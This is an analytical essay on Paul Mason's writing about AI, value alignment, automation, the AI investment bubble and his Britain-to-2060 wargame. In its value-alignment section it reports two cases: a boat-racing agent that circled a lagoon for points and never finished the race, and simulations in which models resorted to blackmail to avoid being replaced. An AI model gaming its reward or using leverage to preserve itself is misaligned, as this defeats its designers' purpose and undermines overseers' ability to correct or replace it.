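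The comparison works well as a warning but is weak as an explanation. The American Interest (2019) pointed out that governments Mason would call neoliberal had recently reasserted control over technology, citing Emmanuel Macron's ban on mobile phones in French schools and the EU's fight for digital privacy. Mason also overstated the problem for Europe when he complained that people had no right even to know what companies and governments were doing with their data. Since May 2018, EU law had let people see the data an organisation held on them and ask about the logic behind important automated decisions. Voters had not become very docile either. In 2016 a majority in Britain ignored the warnings of the financial markets, and Mason had spent years reporting on people who rebelled against those markets.

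### What a human being is for

Mason expects that a machine will this century be clever enough to ask on what basis people demand the right to control it. He told Brooks that people who see themselves only as market actors will reply, "well, we see your point". Mason thinks they need a theory of human nature to give a better answer, and he takes his from Marx. In this theory, humans evolved by accident into imaginative, co-operative beings who use language and build things, and over time they could free themselves from want and change themselves in the process. He bases universal rights on this shared nature.

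He therefore attacks the academic left as well as the far right. Postmodernists had dismissed human nature as a myth, and he thinks their successors, the post-humanists, believe technology has already ended our status as human beings. He traces some of this fatalism to misreadings of quantum mechanics, which he says spread through postmodern theory into the politics of Trump and Brexit. The Irish Times found that account persuasive, although few Trump or Brexit voters can have come across the theory.

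The American Interest agreed that social thinkers should return to human nature, but objected to Mason's version of it. Mason cited Aristotle for the view that humans are social and altruistic, without mentioning that Aristotle also called them political animals, who quarrel over fundamental questions and compete for mastery. Relying on Aristotle is also awkward because he thought some people were slaves by nature, and a theory of human nature leads to universal rights only if equality is already part of it.

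Mason answers the machine's question with a theory. A good theory might persuade people to insist on control, which was his main purpose, but it would not give them control over a machine that understood the theory and disregarded it. For that, the machine's makers would have to get its goals right beforehand.

### Virtue ethics and value alignment

This is the problem of value alignment, which means giving an AI system goals and values that lead to what people want. "We need to align its expectations with our expectations," Mason told Brooks. To show how an AI could follow its instructions but defeat their purpose, he used the example of utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much happiness they produce overall. If people gave an AI that philosophy and asked it how to run society, he said, it would invent an aerosol of morphine and squirt it up their noses.

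A rule against drugging people without their consent would prevent this. Such rules belong to duty-based ethics, which Mason associated with Immanuel Kant and which treats some acts as wrong whatever good they might do. He expected companies to like such rules, and told The Beaver that the average chief executive faced with AI would decide that the company needed "some ethics" and ask for a list. But he thought neither approach explained what a human being should be like. He believed that only Nietzsche and Aristotle did, and that a computer programmed with Nietzsche's ideas would take itself for the Superman and destroy humanity.

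That left Aristotle's virtue ethics, which starts from character. A good act is roughly what someone would do if they had the qualities needed to live well. This approach is attractive for AI because a machine with good character might cope with situations that no rule covers, but it is hard to decide which qualities count. Mason said Aristotle's own list suited "a warrior state" and instead proposed a set of "reflexes" for resisting fascism. He meant these for people, and it is far from obvious that anyone would want them in a machine.

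Mason told The Beaver that he would include "modules" of both utilitarianism and Kant's rules within a larger vision of humanity, but he did not say which should take priority when they conflict. For example, if a medical system could spare a patient a great deal of distress by lying to her, the utilitarian module would recommend the lie and the Kantian one would forbid it.

Putting values into a machine is a separate problem from choosing them. In the Penguin extract, Mason says people must "programme" intelligent machines to achieve human values, as if the main task were to choose the values. Researchers already knew that even a simple goal was hard to state. In 2016, a team at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, because points usually came from racing well. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never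 finished the race.

Developers no longer try to write such values as code. OpenAI and Anthropic set them out in long documents in ordinary English and train their models to follow them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, an approach closer to Mason's virtue ethics than he might have expected from a technology company. The training shapes everyday behaviour but is not reliable. In simulations that Anthropic reported in June 2025, models from several developers, including its own, sometimes resorted to blackmail when a fictional company planned to replace them.

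### Small refusals and larger reforms

In *Clear Bright Future*, Mason concluded that ethical rules, safety standards and prudent regulation would not be enough without something close to a shared moral philosophy, a conclusion he says he did not expect. He wanted people to practise this philosophy through "micro-level resistance", refusing to perform the routines expected of them in a market economy.

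His example for Brooks was the sandwich chain Pret a Manger. Mason said the company sent in mystery customers and docked the pay of a whole shift if one worker failed to smile. He thought customers should tell the staff that they would rather deal with them as human beings, and should resist automated checkouts that try to sell them chocolate. The idea is appealing, but the customer risks nothing by it, while a worker who stops smiling may still be caught by a mystery customer. Mason accepted that individual gestures were not enough, and suggested legal limits on how far companies and governments could use behavioural economics to nudge people.

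Mason based his optimism on history. Factory workers were badly oppressed at first, he told Brooks, but by 1880 skilled workers controlled the factories, and they kept control until about the 1970s. Even if this exaggerates their power, workers have often found ways around systems designed to control them. But skilled workers had power because employers could not run the factories without them. Automation takes that power away, and Mason wanted as much automation as possible. Small refusals would be weaker still against a superhuman AI, which would depend on human co-operation less than an automated factory does.

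Mason's economic programme changed less than his philosophy. Socialist Standard's *Not So Radical* (2020) described it as similar to the one in *PostCapitalism*, which included a basic income, and argued that an economy with money, profits and banks was hardly post-capitalist. Mason emphasised state investment in co-operatives, credit unions and ethical banks when he spoke to The Beaver, but did not explain how this would restrain the technology companies.

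Mason made a more practical proposal for universities, which was to create "virtual faculties" connecting engineers with experts in law and medical ethics elsewhere on campus. Visiting one university, he had found that most of the engineers had not considered that publishing a paper on AI could itself be ethically questionable, though he defended the right to publish. Other universities had the same idea as Mason. Stanford had opened an institute for human-centred AI two months earlier, and Oxford announced one for AI ethics the following month.

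The American Interest, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Leo Strauss, thought Mason had "a flag without an army" to bring about the larger change. Mason pointed to Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and Extinction Rebellion, whose climate protesters were blocking central London when Huck interviewed him. He had some evidence that such movements could change what politicians talked about, because the House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, soon after those protests, though the motion did not oblige the government to do anything. The Irish Times thought the programme utopian but argued that if every other way to survive had failed, it was logical to try utopia. That argument only holds if less ambitious options, such as ordinary regulation, have failed.

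### Columns on automation

In his columns of these years, Mason wrote more about automation and work than about AI systems. In *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*, a New Statesman column of 28 April 2021, he attacked the Labour MP Jon Cruddas, who had defended the dignity of work and denounced "a workless future powered by automation". Mason called that future "the route to human liberation".

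In 2018 IMHO Journal denied that Mason dreamed of a life of play overseen by machines, because he had only written that automation might offer an opportunity to escape work. In 2019 he went further, telling Brooks that his goal was "a decisively automated workless, classless society". In the same interview he conceded much of what worried Cruddas, saying that work had given manual workers their status and that its absence was driving Brexit and the far right. But he argued that unpaid activity could be more fulfilling and that men would have to rethink what it meant to be male. This may be true, but it offered little to a voter who had just lost a job. The workless future was not close either, since by the summer of 2021 British employers were advertising more than a million vacancies, a record at the time.

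Mason's columns for Social Europe from 2023 to June 2026 deal mainly with Europe's security, the far right and Labour's strategy, and none has AI in its title.

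## Defence policy and writing on AI agents, 2024 to 2026

According to his *Biography*, Mason has concentrated on the economics of defence since 2018, and he co-wrote Labour's defence industrial strategy as the party prepared for government in 2024. That May, the Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank, made him its Aneurin Bevan fellow in defence and resilience. He has written reports for it on nuclear rearmament, Britain's strategic culture and economic statecraft. In March 2026 the University of Exeter appointed him an honorary senior research fellow at its Centre for the Public Understanding of Defence and Security. The centre's work on regional emergency planning follows the framework in his report *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*.

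In *PostCapitalism*, Mason wanted as much activity as possible to leave both the market and the state. Rearmament, however, needs a state that can tax, borrow and plan on a large scale, and the state also has a bigger role in his recent writing on AI. Most of that writing has appeared in The New World, the weekly formerly called The New European, and in his newsletter, Conflict & Democracy. The *Biography* also lists a 2026 paper, *Postcapitalism and Agentic AI*, but it does not seem to be publicly available, so his journalism is the best guide to his views on AI agents, systems that are given a task and carry out many steps by themselves.

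### Reds

*Reds: A Global History of Communism* came out in Britain in August 2026 and in the United States in October. It runs from Plato, who imagined a city whose rulers owned no property, to Xi Jinping's China. In *Is the future communist?*, an extract from the book, Mason blames Marx for part of the disaster. Marx expected the working class to prevent a dictatorship, because a class that wanted to abolish all classes would fight any new rulers. Mason writes that Russian workers instead gave up power for privilege in the 1920s, and that many of the most idealistic helped to build Stalin's state. He wants safeguards that Marx never spelled out, including the rule of law and inalienable human rights, and prefers "piling reform upon reform" to revolution.

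Mason also argues that communism collapsed because it "could not coexist with technologies requiring the free flow of information". He adds that capitalism in its current form may not be able to either, and calls AI "an opportunity, not a threat" for people who want to end inequality. China does not fit this explanation well. Mason stresses that it grew rich by capitalist methods, but its Communist Party has kept one-party rule and heavy censorship while Chinese companies have become leading makers of AI. A dictatorship can apparently coexist with information technology if it lets companies profit from it.

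Reviewers of quite different politics liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (2026) called it "deeply researched" and "essential". The Spectator Australia's *The trouble with communism began with Plato* (2026) praised Mason as "an honest historian" who feels that communism was a good idea badly carried out, but whose narrative suggests that it was always a terrible one. The Irish Times' *Reds* (2026) was less enthusiastic, warning that some potential readers might be "inured to his opinions".

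In *Not 'Those' Socialists!*, a review for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Morson (2026) found the history "selective, but not irresponsible". He asked how many failures it would take before people stopped arguing that real communism had not yet been tried. The question is only partly fair to Mason, who rejects central planning and one-party rule outright. But he still believes in a post-capitalist society, and no country has yet built a free one.

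### How the bubble would burst

In *The artificial intelligence bubble, the debt crisis and the threat of war* (Mason, 2025), published on 19 October 2025, Mason predicted a crash. Ten loss-making start-ups, most of them makers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), had gained $1 trillion in value in a year. Much of the money was circulating among the same companies. Nvidia, which makes the chips, was investing its profits in OpenAI and buying services from companies such as Oracle, which in turn needed more chips.

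Mason thought the circle of funding would break if AI stopped improving or if it improved without raising productivity. It might also break simply because Nvidia and Saudi Arabia stopped paying. The model makers would then go bankrupt, the big cloud companies would lose them as customers and share prices would crash. Any government that rescued the investors would risk a debt crisis, since many governments were already paying 3 to 5 per cent to borrow, compared with almost nothing at the start of the decade.

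He therefore expected no rescue, and thought states might let investors lose their money "for the first time in modern history". This overlooks the dotcom crash, when governments let shareholders take enormous losses. Governments didn't rescue shareholders in Enron and WorldCom either, which Mason covered for Newsnight. They saved the banks in 2008 because people's deposits and the payments system depended on them. After an AI crash, governments' response would probably depend more on how much the banks had lent to the industry than on how much shareholders had lost.

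A year later the evidence was mixed. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic still floated on the stock market that November. Mason (2026), in *Will AI kill capitalism?*, put its value at close to $2 trillion and wrote that investors had just bet $85 billion on it. A model maker that can attract that much money while AI shares are falling is not close to the bankruptcy he had described. But he gave no date for the crash, so it could still come.

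Mason also wrote that his thesis "never rested on the achievement of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can out-think humans). This is true, because his 2015 argument was about cheap copying, which needs only ordinary computers and networks. A crash in AI shares would therefore not refute it. But his summary of the argument had changed. In July 2015 he had written that the technology giants "cannot last". He now said that information technology would lead either to an "ultra-monopolised capitalism" or, if people could defeat the monopolies, to islands of non-profit production. The newer version is more believable but harder to test, because the growth of the giants no longer counts against it.

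### Wages and the ownership of information

Mason returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, published in The New World a week after Anthropic revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out cyberattacks. He was now more worried about the machines' owners than about people losing control of the machines, his concern in *Clear Bright Future*. He wrote that the owners would have more power than any monopolist or dictator of the past 200 years "long before any machine out-thinks us".

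He described three views of what AI would do to work. Some economists expected new kinds of job to replace the old ones, as they had after earlier inventions. Others expected people to move into services such as elderly care and dentistry, where customers want a human being. A third group thought that this time new jobs would not replace the old ones, and for this view he cited Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh of the University of Virginia.

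In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks of varying complexity. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, and workers move to the harder ones. Wages can still rise if companies add equipment fast enough for the growing number of people competing for the remaining tasks. But if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it. After that, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and wages collapse. If there is no limit, and enough very complex tasks remain, wages may rise for ever.

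Mason reported the condition correctly but described only the bad outcome. He also wrote that wages would lag behind productivity long before the collapse, "causing a slump in consumption". That slump does not come from Korinek and Suh. In their model, people invest whatever they do not consume, so low wages cannot leave goods unsold. A slump may still happen in a real economy, but that claim needs a separate argument.

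Mason's remedy was "to erode the property rights of information owners". Society would reward the creators of knowledge and then treat that knowledge as a public good. He again drew on Romer and Arrow, whose work he had used in 2015 to argue that intellectual property creates artificial scarcity.

A general weakening of copyright might help the owners Mason wants to restrain, because AI companies already want weaker copyright in the books and articles they train on. The companies' own most valuable information is their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. They protect the weights mainly by keeping them secret, so abolishing copyright would not give a government a copy. The government would have to force the companies to publish the weights, which would also make them available to criminals and hostile states.

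Some companies, such as Mistral in France, publish their weights anyway. A large open model may have about a trillion weights, which at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Copying them therefore costs very little, as Mason's theory requires. The strongest open models are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed ones. This is good evidence that a few American companies may fail to monopolise AI, although the free models come from rival companies, not from the volunteers Mason had in mind in 2015.

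Running a model, however, uses electricity and time on expensive chips, and an agent working through hundreds of steps uses far more of both than a single answer does. If a model costs £1 billion to train and 50p to run for each job, free weights mean that users no longer have to pay back the billion, but somebody still has to pay the 50p. The chips are also rivalrous, since one customer's job delays another's. In his column, Mason dismissed the cost of servers and energy as low, which is true of a song but not of an AI agent. While chips were scarce, free weights might shift much of the economic rent from the companies that make models to those that own data centres.

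*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, recommends less drastic ways to deal with the owners: taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law and making companies pay the environmental costs of AI. Unlike Mason's remedy, such taxes would reach the owners of chips as well as the owners of models.

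### Agents and the power of workers

In early 2026 the consultancy Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional report written as if in October 2028. More than 22 million people viewed it. In its scenario, AI first causes a boom. Then companies replace white-collar staff with it, and those workers spend less and struggle to pay their mortgages, so other companies cut costs by replacing more staff. AI also gives every shopper an expert adviser, which ruins businesses that profit from their customers' ignorance.

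Mason replied in *Will AI destroy capitalism?*, published in The New World, probably in February or March, since it discusses Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military use of Claude as current news. He thought Citrini was right about the processes but possibly wrong about their speed. He was less alarmed because in the short term AI was "giving workers more power, not less". He wrote that people who worked from home seemed to use it most, and that it spared them tedious tasks while the products they worked on still sold at the old price. He was also encouraged by user communities that gave away what they built.

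Mason called part of this evidence anecdotal, and it fits the self-employed much better than employees. If a freelance writer charges £2,000 for a report and AI cuts the work from ten days to six, the writer gains four days, at least until clients notice and offer less. An employee who saves four days usually gets more work, because the time belongs to the employer. In Mason's own example, a graduate student also loses paid work. While researching *Reds*, Mason still needed a Russian-speaking human to find a rare Bolshevik memoir, but he no longer had to pay a student to compile a bibliography.

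Payroll records suggest that such students have reason to worry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used data on millions of American workers. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs had kept their positions. Software companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom, but the decline remained when the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms. So AI may well help experienced workers who can direct it, as Mason found in his own case, while removing the junior jobs in which people get that experience.

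The longer-term effect is less certain. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents could widen or reduce existing divisions, depending on who has access to them and how capable the agents are. Forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable also differ widely, as *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows. Mason, who had covered corporate computing since the mid-1990s, had usually felt sure that the hype would meet economic limits, but this time he wrote, "I genuinely do not know where it leads, or how fast."

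### The wargame

By November Mason sounded much more certain. In the column he published just after Anthropic's flotation, he described a wargame he had built to simulate a struggle over AI in Britain up to 2060. He wrote that he could not make it produce a stable capitalism, no matter how hard he "tweaked the starting values".

He began with forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, and the AI company Anthropic. By his account, the OBR's most optimistic estimate is that AI will raise productivity by 0.8 per cent over ten years. That would hardly be noticeable, so he may mean 0.8 percentage points a year, which would add up to about 8 per cent. He also describes an extreme OBR scenario for 2075, in which the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages, falls from 40 to 20 per cent. He reports that in Anthropic's most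 extreme scenario for America, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and unemployment 11 per cent by 2030.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every canonical model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. But a smaller share does not always mean lower wages. If the economy grew by only 1.5 per cent a year, it would roughly double in 50 years, so total wages would stay about the same even if labour's share halved. Workers would have gained nothing in half a century, which might well cause a revolt, but income tax would bring in about as much as before.

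Mason complained that such scenarios rarely consider the social struggles that rapid change might cause. Some economists do, including Carvalho at Oxford, who argues that without stronger competition policy and changes to political institutions, inequality could exceed anything in history and the expected growth might never arrive. Mason turned the struggle into a game with five factions: the state, the workers, established British companies such as Tesco and the high-street banks, the American AI giants, and China, which wants to flood Europe with cheap goods and open-source AI.

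The game lasts six electoral cycles, each a little under six years. In every cycle the factions choose tactics, from mild attempts at coexistence to a mass strike against AI or a ban on corporate ownership of it. The factions remember what failed and can bear grudges. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 per cent of voters, the state has to ally with either the British or the American companies to avoid running out of money. Mason played the game slowly with people, then ran it tens of thousands of times as a Monte Carlo simulation, randomly varying the inputs to see how often each outcome occurred.

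However many times the model is run, the results only show what its rules imply. To take a much simpler example than Mason's model, suppose capitalism has a 30 per cent chance of breaking down in each cycle and never recovers once it does. Its chance of surviving all six cycles is 0.7 to the sixth power, or 12 per cent. If the chance of breakdown is 10 per cent per cycle, the chance of survival rises to 53 per cent. A million runs would confirm both survival figures very precisely, but they would not help anyone decide whether 10 or 30 per cent was closer to the truth.

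By the same arithmetic, Mason's result looks odd. If he means that no run ended in a stable capitalism, then even with 20,000 runs the chance of breakdown in this simple model would have to be about 80 per cent or more in every cycle. Chance events accumulating over 34 years would not produce a rate that high, which suggests that something in the rules makes stability nearly impossible, whatever the starting values.

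One candidate is the rule about money. Mason says that when the wage share collapses, "there is only corporation tax" left to fund the state, so the government must choose between two groups of companies. But VAT raises considerably more than corporation tax in Britain, and a government could also tax land, capital gains or the use of AI. VAT revenue would fall if workers had less to spend, though the state could tax the owners of AI and pay benefits that people would then spend. The game might end differently if it included these options.

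The definition of "stable" matters as well. Between 1990 and 2024, also 34 years, Britain went through a banking collapse, Brexit and a pandemic, and remained capitalist. Mason could test the rules by starting the game with the conditions of 1990. If the game never produces that outcome, the rules are too harsh.

In almost all runs of the game where the state stays democratic, it sides with British business and the workers to stop the American giants extracting extreme rents. In many of the runs, Britain goes on to become post-capitalist. The alliance is very close to the one between bond traders and Trotskyists that Mason called for in 2016, and he may have built his politics into the rules without meaning to. The condition that the state stays democratic also leaves out an important danger. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* warns that the concentration of capital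 in AI gives technology companies more reason to capture their regulators.

If Britain resists in the game, it has to accept second-rate AI and companies that are less productive than their American rivals. The government has so far promised the opposite. Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, pledged the fastest AI adoption in the G7, according to Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Financing the agentic economy*. Her plans included a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but Anthropic raised more than a hundred times as much in its flotation.

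The loss of productivity may also be smaller than Mason assumes. If open models stay only some months behind closed ones, British companies could use them and lose little, and many might do so without any struggle between factions. But the strongest open models are Chinese, so this would give the Chinese faction in the game part of what it wants.
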